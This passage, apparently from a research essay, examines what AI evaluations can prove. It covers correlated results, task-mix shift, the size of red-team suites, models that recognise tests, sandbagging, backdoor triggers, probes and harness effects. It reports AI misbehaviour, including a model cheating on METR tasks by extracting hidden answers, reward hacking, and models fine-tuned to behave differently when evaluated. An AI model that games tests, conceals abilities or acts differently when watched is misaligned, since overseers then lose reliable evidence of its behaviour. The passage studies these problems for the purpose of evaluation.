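Miller's figures for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, imply a correlation of about 0.5 between scores on questions about the same passage. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large, which corresponds to a design effect of about 9. The standard error was 1.88 times as large for MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.1 times as large for RACE-H, another reading test. Because the effect of grouping varies so much between tests, evaluators need to measure it rather than guess it.

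Correlated results also weaken claims that a system *cannot* do something. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026) gives exact tests of whether a system's true success rate is below a safety threshold, given *k* successes in *n* independent trials. If an agent failed 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task, an evaluator could rule out a success rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. If the attempts came in ten families, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, then under a standard model of correlated results the evaluator could rule out only rates above about 10%.

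It isn't always obvious what counts as one trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce something harmful. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, each based on its reply to the last, has run one trial, not 100. Kaur also discusses Anthropic's report that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and in one of the four cases the attack disrupted the model only about half the time. These results can be used to estimate the share of prompts that can cause harm, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the published figures don't include enough information to calculate the harm rate per response.

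Some statistical models handle such grouping directly. *HiBayES*, a method from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats repeated attempts as grouped within tasks, tasks within subdomains, and subdomains within broader domains. This gives a more accurate margin of error, but only for tasks like those in the test.

### A different mix of tasks

Of the 100 test tasks, 80 were short and 20 were long. Suppose that 30% of the company's tasks are short and 70% are long. The test and deployment tasks then come from different populations, but the company can correct for this if it knows its own mix. Its overall success rate is the average of the agent's success rates on each kind of task, weighted by how common each kind is:

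P(*Y* | deployment) = Σₓ P(*Y* | *x*, deployment) P(*x* | deployment)

Here *Y* stands for success and *x* for a kind of task. This equation always holds, but the company can't use it yet, because it has no deployment results from which to calculate P(*Y* | *x*, deployment). The independence assumption provides a substitute:

P(*Y* | *x*, deployment) = P(*Y* | *x*, test)

Putting this into the first equation gives

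P(*Y* | deployment) = Σₓ P(*Y* | *x*, test) P(*x* | deployment)

The agent solved 90% of the short test tasks and 40% of the long ones, so the forecast is

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%

The expected success rate has dropped from 80% to 55% even though the agent is no worse at either kind of task.

The correction works only if the test includes every kind of task that occurs in deployment. It also gives the 20 long tasks 70% of the weight in the forecast, so the 95% interval around 55% runs from about 40% to 70%, much wider than the one around the original score.

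The company may not know its future mix of tasks either. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that past conversations with a language model don't determine what users will send next, since that may depend on the model's own responses, the interface and the way people organise their work. Engineers who see the agent do well on short repairs may start giving it longer ones, which would change the mix of tasks that the company used to predict its success.

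### When an unmeasured factor does no harm

Now suppose that half of the company's long tasks come with contradictory instructions. One document tells the agent to keep an old feature, say, and another tells it to remove that feature. None of the test tasks had this problem, and it cuts the agent's success rate on long tasks from 40% to 10%. The true success rate in deployment is

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%) = 44.5%

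The 55% forecast was too high because it treated all long tasks alike. With only 100 test tasks, the 40% to 70% interval happens to be wide enough to include the true rate. With 1,000 test tasks in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 50% to 60% and exclude the true rate.

The size of such an error depends on two things. Let *U* be the hidden variable, and suppose that the setting makes no further difference once *X* and *U* are both fixed. For tasks of kind *x*, the success rate in deployment minus the success rate in the test is

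Σᵤ P(*Y* | *x*, *u*) × [P(*u* | *x*, deployment) − P(*u* | *x*, test)]

When the factor is either present or absent, the difference in success rate between the test and deployment is the factor's effect on success multiplied by the difference in how often it occurs. Contradictory instructions lower success by 30 percentage points, and they occur in 50% of long tasks in deployment but in none in the test, so the success rate on long tasks is 15 points lower in deployment. Since 70% of the company's tasks are long, the overall rate falls by 10.5 points, from 55% to 44.5%.

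An unmeasured factor is harmless if, given *X*, it doesn't affect *Y*, or if it has the same distribution in both settings. Contradictory instructions wouldn't matter if the agent could always tell which one to follow. They also wouldn't make the forecast wrong if half of the long test tasks had contained them too. The agent would then have solved 25% of those tasks, and the forecast would have been 44.5% even if nobody had noticed the contradictions.

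An evaluator therefore doesn't have to list every factor that affects performance, and couldn't. Test tasks chosen at random from the company's own recent work would tend to match deployment on many unmeasured factors, including ones nobody has thought of. They would not match it on factors that come from the test environment, such as a simulated tool that behaves differently from the real one.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that this second kind of mismatch can be much larger than the first. The OpenAI team took real users' conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the successor model, GPT-5.4, write the next reply. They used the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rates in GPT-5.4's deployment. After its release, they repeated the procedure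 with conversations from GPT-5.4's users. They could then isolate the effect of the change in conversations by comparing the two sets of simulated replies, and the effect of the simulated environment by comparing the second set with GPT-5.4's real replies.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model). The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. So the conversations were a fairly good match, and most of the worst errors came from differences in the environment. This result concerns misbehaviour, not capability, and compares two successive models with similar users. A company whose tasks look nothing like a benchmark could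 easily find the opposite.

### How far red-team tests fall short

Kaur sets out three conditions that a safety evaluation must meet before its results support any conclusions about deployment. Statistical sufficiency means that the test is large enough to distinguish a real difference in safety from chance. Distributional validity means that the test inputs represent those in deployment. Structural generalization means that good results extend beyond the test inputs because the model is safe in some general way and hasn't merely learned to pass. A model that refuses a harmful request but complies when someone rephrases it in the past tense fails this last condition. The hidden variable here is the wording, which affects the outcome, and attackers use wordings that the test left out.

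Kaur examined eight widely used test suites to see how well current practice meets the first condition. If a model produces harmful output on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that it produces none on *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. AdvBench, one of the best-known suites, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight has 2,100.

| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result with 520 prompts | With 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance below 5% |
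|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to detect a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none is large enough to detect a rate of 1 in 1,000. To detect a rate of 1 in 100,000, even the largest would have to be about 140 times bigger. These figures assume that the prompts are independent. If a suite contains families of similar prompts, an unsafe model is even more likely to complete it without a harmful response.

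Kaur doesn't conclude that the tests are worthless. A test can give strong evidence about common harms even if it gives almost none about rare ones. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the odds in favour of the lower rate are multiplied by about 14. Even a single harmful output would favour the lower rate, because the higher rate would typically produce about five. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on the same prompts multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

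To assess distributional validity, Kaur compared the prompts in two test suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts were between 3.1 and 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows that the suites don't represent ordinary use, but their designers wanted them to resemble attacks, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks for comparison. Textual similarity is also an imperfect guide, because a difference in wording makes the forecast less reliable only if it affects the model's behaviour.

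If a model is dangerous only on a type of request that almost never occurs among the test prompts, it can get a perfect score on a very large test and still cause harm constantly in deployment. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking test inputs to deployment inputs, a perfect score places no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment.

### Systems that can recognise a test

A rock's fall doesn't depend on whether anyone is conducting an experiment. It may depend on air pressure, but the experimenter can measure that and allow for it. An AI system, however, may respond to signs that it is being tested, as a driver may slow down on seeing a speed camera. If it does, its estimate of whether it is being tested is a hidden variable.

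A system's guess about whether it is being tested is an unusually hard variable to make harmless. The better the system is at recognising tests, the more the distribution of its guesses differs between test and deployment. An evaluator who learns about contradictory instructions can add some to the test, but cannot add cases that are not part of a test. The evaluator can only make the test look more like deployment, or try to show that the system's guess doesn't affect the behaviour in question.

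Training may make the problem worse. Developers who see a model misbehave in a test can retrain it until the misbehaviour stops. If the model misbehaves only when nothing suggests it is being tested, they see nothing to correct. Repeated testing and retraining could therefore remove the misbehaviour that tests reveal and leave the rest.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, distinguish this problem, in which the same task leads to different behaviour in different contexts, from a change in the mix of inputs. They measure it by subtracting the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions from its rate under deployment-like conditions. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and its developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of deployment cases. If other evidence shows that test conditions suppress scheming by 20 percentage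 points, the deployment rate is 25% and the claim is false, although the test seemed to support it. They also prove that an average score over both kinds of context can't reveal the difference.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might behave well because it has detected a test, or badly because it has detected a simulation in which its actions have no real consequences. An evaluator who knows only that a model recognises tests therefore can't tell whether its score is too good or too bad. Successes under test conditions still show that the model *can* do something, but they don't establish how often it will do it in deployment.

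A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), experiments suggest that three things are partly separate: detecting an evaluation, acting differently because of it, and having an internal representation of the evaluation that researchers can manipulate. Evidence that a model recognises a test is therefore a reason to look for a change in behaviour, but evaluators have to measure that change separately.

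A model's suspicion that it is being tested can be harmless to the inference even if it affects behaviour. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion that arises from the task from suspicion that arises from the environment. If a strange request makes a model suspect a test, and users make equally strange requests in deployment, the model will be about as suspicious in both settings and the test remains a reasonable guide. Suspicion caused by an obviously fake file system will arise only in the test.

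### Systems that change quickly

Another objection is that AI systems change too fast for induction to work. Astronomers could combine many years of observations of Mars because it stayed much the same. A developer may replace a model within months, and the scaffolding around it may change every week. By the time evaluators have learned how a coding agent behaves, the deployed agent may be a different system.

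The objection doesn't affect predictions about a fixed version. If the company uses the same model, tools and instructions that the evaluator tested, progress elsewhere doesn't affect how well the agent repairs its code, however fast it is. Predicting how the next version will behave also requires assuming that it will perform like the old one on tasks with the same features. Rapid progress doesn't by itself make that assumption false, because a quick series of changes might not affect the relevant behaviour, though even one small update could transform it.

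Williams and colleagues found that the rates of 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they studied changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the other 11 changed by more. Assuming that every rate would stay the same predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour about as well overall as the simulation did, although the simulation was usually better for the rates that changed most. Rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that variation, so a model's name does not reliably indicate whether the system has stayed the same.

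Frequent changes do leave evaluators less time to gather evidence about each version, and retesting everything after every update may cost more than a developer will pay. The objection is strongest for a system that learns from its work or rewrites its own scaffolding during deployment. By its hundredth task, such a system may no longer be the one that evaluators tested, even if nobody has released a new version.

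## What hidden variables leave undetermined

Even if a system stays the same and passes every test an evaluator runs, the results may not show what it will do when some unmeasured factor changes. Some researchers think that, in principle, no amount of behaviour observed under test can by itself settle how a system will behave in deployment. This goes further than the cautious view, which asks evaluators to claim less until they have more evidence. Several of these researchers have tried to prove their position mathematically.

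### Lower bounds without upper bounds

The most familiar version is Barnett and Thiergart's claim that evaluations set lower but not upper bounds on capability. One reason is weak elicitation. Another is that a system can learn from examples it encounters while working, so an agent only partly competent at the steps of a cyberattack might learn the rest during the attack.

Evaluators who are better than attackers at eliciting a model's abilities may be able to rule out misuse, but a model acting on its own might use abilities that nobody had managed to elicit. It might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly in a test. Developers can try to prevent sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on correct answers, but somebody has to write those answers, and Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can write examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

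*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) offers a formal explanation for tasks that involve telling things apart. Someone with normal colour vision can pretend to be colour-blind by answering as a colour-blind person would, but a colour-blind person can't keep pretending to have normal vision, because a thorough tester will eventually ask about two shades that the person can't tell apart. Similarly, an AI system that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. Stronger elicitation doesn't solve this, though an evaluator that draws finer distinctions may. A developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability is therefore assuming that the model cooperates.

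Even a lower bound needs an assumption if it is to cover new tasks. A look-up table containing only the coding agent's outputs for the 100 test tasks would also score 80%, but it couldn't repair anything at the company. Conversely, an agent that recognised those 100 tasks and returned a useless repair for each would score zero, even if it repaired all other code perfectly.

People dismiss both possibilities for real coding agents because of what they know about how developers build and train models, not because of anything in the 100 results. Good results on a second set of tasks wouldn't help, because a bigger table could include those tasks too.

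### A medical AI with two possible internal models

It is more interesting to ask what remains undetermined about a competent, consistent system than about a look-up table. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI acts as if it had an internal model of cause and effect and chose whatever that model implies is best. They don't claim that the AI literally contains such a model.

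They also assume that the AI is grounded in the environment where people observe it. This means that its internal model gives the right probabilities for the effects of every decision it could make there:

P̂_d(**V**) = P_d(**V**) for every decision *d*

**V** stands for all the measured variables. P_d gives their real probabilities when the AI takes decision *d*, and P̂_d gives their probabilities in the AI's internal model. An observer who knows a grounded AI's goal can predict its choice in this environment.

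An AI's decisions become difficult to predict when its environment changes. Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable in the new environment if an observer can rule out at least one decision, because every internal model that fits the observations implies that some other decision is better. They call it strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

In their example, an AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to help as many patients as possible. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is at level 0 or 1, and on unmeasured factors such as a patient's attitude to health. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, which the observer can't tell apart. A second drug now fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The table shows who recovers under treatments 0 and 1, in that order, according to two possible internal models.

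| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Recovery before the drug (both models) | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No, yes | No, yes | No, yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No, yes | No, no | Yes, no |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| Share who recover | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

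Without the drug, the two models make the same predictions for every patient, so watching the AI treat a million people wouldn't reveal which model it uses. With the drug, the AI will choose treatment 1 if it uses model A and treatment 0 if it uses model B. The models have to make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, because the drug doesn't change these patients' blood pressure. They can differ on the other three types, since nobody has seen those patients at level 1.

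The AI's choice in this example also affects how well it performs. If model A is true of the patients and the AI uses model B, which its record would not have revealed, it will choose treatment 0, and 20% of patients will recover instead of 80%.

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when someone fixes a variable in this way. To find out whether the AI might choose treatment 0, the observer compares the worst case for treatment 1 with the best case for treatment 0. Patients who were already at level 1 make up 40% of the total. Treatment 1 helps all of them and treatment 0 helps half. For the remaining 60%, the observer supposes that treatment 1 never works and treatment 0 always does. The comparison is then

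40% − (20% + 60%) = −40 percentage points

A positive result would mean that treatment 1 is better under every internal model that fits the data. The result is negative, so some model that fits the data favours treatment 0, and the observer can't rule out treatment 0. The reverse comparison gives −80 points, so the observer can't rule out treatment 1 either.

Whether the observer can rule out a treatment depends largely on how often the new condition occurred before the change. If 90% of patients had already been at level 1, with the same recovery rates among them, treatment 1 would have helped at least 90% of all patients and treatment 0 at most 55%, so the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. In this example, ruling it out requires more than two-thirds of patients to have been at level 1.

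### What narrows the range

An observer can narrow the range of possible choices by watching the AI in more environments, particularly ones where people have deliberately fixed some of the relevant variables. Knowing more about what changed also helps. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, the observer can't rule out any choice, and treatment 0 might be better by as much as 100 percentage points in the AI's internal model. If the AI and the observer both learn that 90% of the new patients are at level 1, compared with 40% before, treatment 0's greatest possible advantage for a patient at level 1 falls to roughly 55 points, which still isn't enough to settle the choice.

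Knowledge of causes can tighten the bounds further. If no unmeasured factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, the outcomes of patients already at level 1 would show what happens when a drug puts everyone at that level. Treatment 1 would then help all patients and treatment 0 half of them, so an AI that knew this would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds also tighten under the weaker assumption that patients are comparable in this way after the observer groups them by some measured characteristic.

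Relaxing the other assumptions has the opposite effect. When the drug fixes everyone at level 1, treatment 0's greatest possible advantage is 40 points if the AI's internal probabilities are exactly right, but about 55 points if they can be off by up to 0.1 (measured by total variation distance, the largest difference in probability for any event). The AI may also have picked up a goal that only resembles the intended one. If it counts as healthy at least 90% of the cases that the intended measure does, the bound is 64 points. If nobody knows how the two goals are related, the AI's behaviour doesn't limit its choices at all.

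An agent's choices reveal more about its model of the world when it pursues many goals than when it repeats a single kind of decision. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an observer can use a competent enough agent's choices alone to recover an approximate model of how the environment responds to actions. Intuitively, how an agent pursues a goal is evidence of what it expects each action to do. The recovered model's error shrinks as the agent fails less often or achieves longer sequences of goals. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it can sometimes achieve long enough sequences of goals.

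*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that an observer can reliably infer an agent's model of the environment from its behaviour only where the agent is competent enough. Elsewhere, someone can construct a false model that makes the behaviour look just as competent. General agents typically come close to the best possible performance only at certain critical steps, so an observer can reliably recover only the parts of the model around those steps. A company might learn a lot about how its coding agent predicts familiar tools will respond, but almost nothing about its predictions for a tool it rarely uses.

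### A factor that testing rarely meets

A company that tests a self-driving car mostly in dry weather will learn little about how it performs for someone who drives through snow every day. Srivastava (2026) uses this example in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* to introduce systems whose behaviour changes when a hidden factor, called the trigger, is present. In a black-box evaluation, the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs.

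Let ε be the probability of the trigger in a test case, δ its probability in a deployment case, and *L* the difference it makes to the average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. A passive evaluator draws *m* test cases at random. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ, and in that event an unsafe system produces the same results as a safe one. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two systems, any estimate of the deployment risk will have an expected error of at least

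(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

If a trigger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each test, the chance of missing it in 10,000 independent tests is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Suppose the trigger is present in half of deployment cases and always makes the unsafe system fail, so that this system's failure rate in deployment is 50 percentage points higher than the safe system's. The formula then gives an expected error of at least 4.6 percentage points.

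This result assumes that the unsafe system shows no sign of the problem when the trigger is absent. If a car that fails in snow also drove slightly oddly on wet roads, its testers would have a clue. The result also assumes that testers keep sampling at random, but a tester who suspected that snow was a problem could drive somewhere snowy.

Srivastava's second theorem covers adaptive evaluators, who choose each input after seeing the replies to earlier ones and can use any input they like. To frustrate them, the proof scatters triggers randomly across all possible inputs using a hash function, a rule that here assigns each input an effectively random number. Any new input then has a probability ε of being a trigger, however cleverly the evaluator chooses it. The largest expected error across the systems in this construction is at least

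(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε)

The formula no longer contains the deployment rate δ. If triggers are scattered at random, on average they also make up a share ε of deployment inputs, so the evaluator can miss only a small risk. With the same trigger and 1,000 tests, the bound is only about 0.002 percentage points, and with 10,000 tests it is zero. The theorem correctly implies that adaptive questioning can't find such triggers any faster, but it doesn't show that an adaptive evaluator could overlook a large risk.

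Srivastava restores a large gap using cryptography. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Every deployment input carries a code that triggers the unsafe behaviour and that only someone with the key could have made, so an evaluator without the key has almost no chance of finding a working code. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also requires that the evaluator can't compute the function in the easy direction, since otherwise they could make codes themselves.

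That worry is realistic for a model in which someone has planted a back door and supplies the codes. It hardly applies to the company's coding agent, because engineers who write contradictory instructions don't attach secret codes to them.

### Identical in testing, different outside it

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a more general result about alignment, meaning whether a system follows the intended norms. The proof assumes that an evaluation covers only a finite set of interactions, that systems can respond to cues correlated with being tested, and that at least two possible systems behave identically in every interaction the evaluation covers but differently elsewhere.

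So no behavioural test restricted to those interactions can distinguish the two systems. The probability of any sequence of questions and answers is the product of the evaluator's probabilities of asking each question and the system's probabilities of giving each answer. If both systems answer every covered question with the same probabilities, they produce every set of test results with the same probability.

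Santos-Grueiro doesn't present this as a universal impossibility result, and the third assumption nearly assumes the conclusion. The theorem is more useful as a guide to what an evaluator must rule out. To infer deployment behaviour, an evaluator needs a reason to think that no such pair exists or that its dangerous member is improbable.

In one simulation, an agent has to cross a grid that contains a bridge without stepping in lava. In testing, guardrails always surround the bridge. A robust agent avoids lava whether or not it sees guardrails, while a conditional agent takes a risky shortcut when there are few of them. Over 100,000 test runs each, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional agent 0.008%. In a simulated deployment where the guardrails were present only half the time, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional agent 48.4%. An evaluator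 who removed some guardrails from the test layouts would have seen the difference at once, but would first have had to suspect that guardrails mattered.

Santos-Grueiro also limits how far behaviour can differ between test and deployment:

*V* ≤ √(2 × *I*)

*V* is the largest difference between test and deployment in the probability of any action or set of actions, and *I* is the information about the setting in everything the system observes. Suppose test and deployment are equally likely, and a system's only evidence about the setting is a yes-or-no cue that is right 60% of the time. The cue carries about 0.02 nats of information, so the rate of any behaviour can differ between the two settings by at most 20 percentage points. Making a test harder to distinguish from deployment therefore reduces what a conditional system could hide. But a 20-point difference is large for dangerous behaviour,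 and a system that sees a long conversation may be able to combine many cues.

To show that such a system can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, to output a "refuse" label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and a "comply" label when told that it was deployed. With the wording used in training, it produced the correct label every time, even on new prompts. With paraphrased instructions, it did so in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%), and in about two-thirds of cases it produced neither label. Training can therefore make a model's behaviour depend on signs of testing, but here that dependence was fragile, and an evaluator who reworded the instructions would have noticed a problem.

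### How probable the rival explanation is

Two hypotheses that fit the test results equally well can differ in probability. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the coding agent succeeds only when it detects a test, and a 99% chance that its performance doesn't depend on signs of testing. If both hypotheses give the observed results the same probability, the evaluator should still give the first a 1% chance afterwards, however many tests there were.

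Defenders of behavioural testing can reply that 1% may be low enough. If the agent otherwise fails on 20% of tasks, a 1% chance that it would fail on all of them in deployment raises the company's expected failure rate to only 20.8%. The company would gain more from finding out how well the agent handles vague descriptions. But a regulator who wants the chance of a catastrophe to be below one in a million can't ignore a 1% chance of dangerous behaviour that testing has done nothing to reduce.

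The mathematical results don't supply that 1%, or any other probability. Bellot and colleagues' bounds include every internal model that fits the observations, however strange, and Srivastava says explicitly that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave like the constructed ones. Some rivals deserve far more attention than others. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a table of exactly 100 answers, but it is easier to see why it would produce a model that behaves better when it notices a test, because developers correct the misbehaviour that their tests reveal. Experiments are needed to measure how often performance changes with the setting.

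How much a rival explanation matters also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *When can we trust model evaluations?*, a forum post, says that behavioural evaluations are likely to be fine for capabilities, but that judging alignment probably requires understanding how the model works inside. This is persuasive when the evidence is success on fresh tasks, because a system that solves a difficult new problem has shown that it can. It is less persuasive when the evaluator wants to show that a dangerous capability is absent, since a capable system could fail on purpose.

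### What knowledge of training and internals could add

Training records can give an evaluator some reason to rule out particular rivals. Bellot and colleagues suggest that grounding may be a reasonable assumption when developers trained an AI by reinforcement learning in the relevant environment. If the medical AI had trained on patients whose blood pressure a drug had fixed at level 1, and had learned the effects of both treatments there, the disagreement between models A and B would disappear. The developer would still need to check that the training worked and that the AI had the intended goal.

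An evaluator who can look inside a model might look for the trigger without waiting for it to cause a failure. Srivastava considers a probe, a program that examines the model's internal activity and flags inputs on which it thinks the trigger is active. If the probe's error rates are known, the evaluator can correct for them:

trigger rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

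Suppose a probe flags 90% of inputs with the trigger and 10% of inputs without it. If it flags 42% of deployment inputs, the trigger is active on (42 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 40%, of them. An evaluator who had seen the trigger in almost none of the test cases would then know that it is much more common in deployment.

But an evaluator who knows how often a trigger is active still doesn't know how much harm it does. Srivastava claims that a probe like this one would let an evaluator estimate deployment risk to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, from about 62,000 test samples and as many deployment samples. In the proof, Srivastava assumes that the test samples are enough to measure how badly the system does when the trigger is active. With a trigger probability of 1 in 10,000, only about six test samples would contain the trigger, so the guarantee doesn't hold for the rare triggers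 that motivated it. An evaluator who could score random deployment cases directly would need about 740 of them to get the same precision without a probe.

A probe is more useful for guiding a search. An evaluator could look for inputs that activate it and then test the system on those. But the probe has to recognise the right trigger, and training it to do so usually requires examples with and without that trigger. If nobody has thought of contradictory instructions as a problem, nobody will have collected those examples.

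*What Lies Beyond Perception* proposes a check that changes the model instead of its inputs. It predicts that adding random noise to the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, should make a model that is hiding an ability go back to answering without concealment. Performance should improve less on tasks that need more layers of processing. If a model did improve, there would be reason to suspect concealment, since noise is unlikely to supply a missing ability. Failure to improve would be weaker evidence that the model was hiding nothing, especially on demanding tasks.

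Developers can also try to make a model less sensitive to the setting. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that the difference between test and deployment behaviour depends on how much information about the setting reaches the internal representations that guide the model's decisions. The paper's training method penalises a model when a probe can read the setting from a chosen part of its internal activity. On two open models, the method reduced three kinds of deliberately constructed misbehaviour: agreeing with false scientific claims to please a user, writing insecure code in response to a trigger, and leaking memorised data. It did no measurable harm to the models' usefulness.

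The internal evidence was less clear. For the insecure code, the misbehaviour fell even though the probe could still read the setting, which may mean the model stored the same information in several places. In some runs on the other model, the misbehaviour disappeared and then came back as the penalty increased. If the probe failed, a developer could conclude that it no longer found the information in this part of the model. But a different probe might still find it there, or the rest of the model might still have access to it.

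## Evidence that performance changes with the setting

An overlooked factor matters only if it changes the results. Several teams have recently changed such factors on purpose, and others have found them by accident. If a score changes while the tasks stay the same, the capability may be unstable, meaning that the system loses it when an irrelevant detail changes. Something may instead be masking the capability, blocking its effect without removing it. Or the change may have been to part of the system itself, so that the evaluator tested a different system the second time. A company can remove a mask or choose which system to deploy, but it can't rely on an unstable capability without retesting it in each new setting.

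### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. A harness, the software that runs the test, shows the model each state of the game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for one model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and condenses the record when it grows too long.

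| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different levels of effort, but the gap at maximum effort was still 36 percentage points. The effect of effort also depended on the harness. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one in the Provider Adapter, where there was almost nothing left to gain. An evaluator who varied effort in only one harness would have concluded that it mattered a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the harness.

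The likely cause was already known from an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI sells the model and so has a reason to prefer the higher score, but ARC Prize ran the September comparison itself and found a gap in the same direction.

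This is hard to explain as an unstable capability, since neither setting gives the model any information about how to solve the games. The scores rose when the model could use what it had already worked out, as they should when a mask is removed. The lower score isn't a mistake, because ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions and believes that a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The better harness for forecasting deployment is the one that more closely resembles the product. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex keep the reasoning and condense long records, so the Provider Adapter is the closer match for those products. A company whose software discarded the reasoning after each step would be deploying the weaker system.

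Readers who overlook the harness may credit the model with the harness's effect. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9% as evidence that the model "saturates" the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how that figure spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and says that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%. The newer model is still far better, but 37 of the 92 points in the popular comparison came from switching harnesses.

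### One set of runs, three results

A result can also change when the system and its surroundings stay the same. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time skilled people need, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

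METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure and gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours).

These rules measure different things. Suppose that in 4 of its 12 failures on long tasks, the coding agent had passed the automatic checks by cheating. Its success rate on the 20 long tasks is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% (8 out of 16) if the evaluator leaves those four runs out. A company that wants working code needs the 40% figure. The 60% figure shows how often the agent can pass the checks by any means.

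The 50% figure is calculated much as Harding and Sharadin recommend, by scoring only genuine attempts. This approach can make estimates less precise. When METR excluded the runs that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval became very wide.

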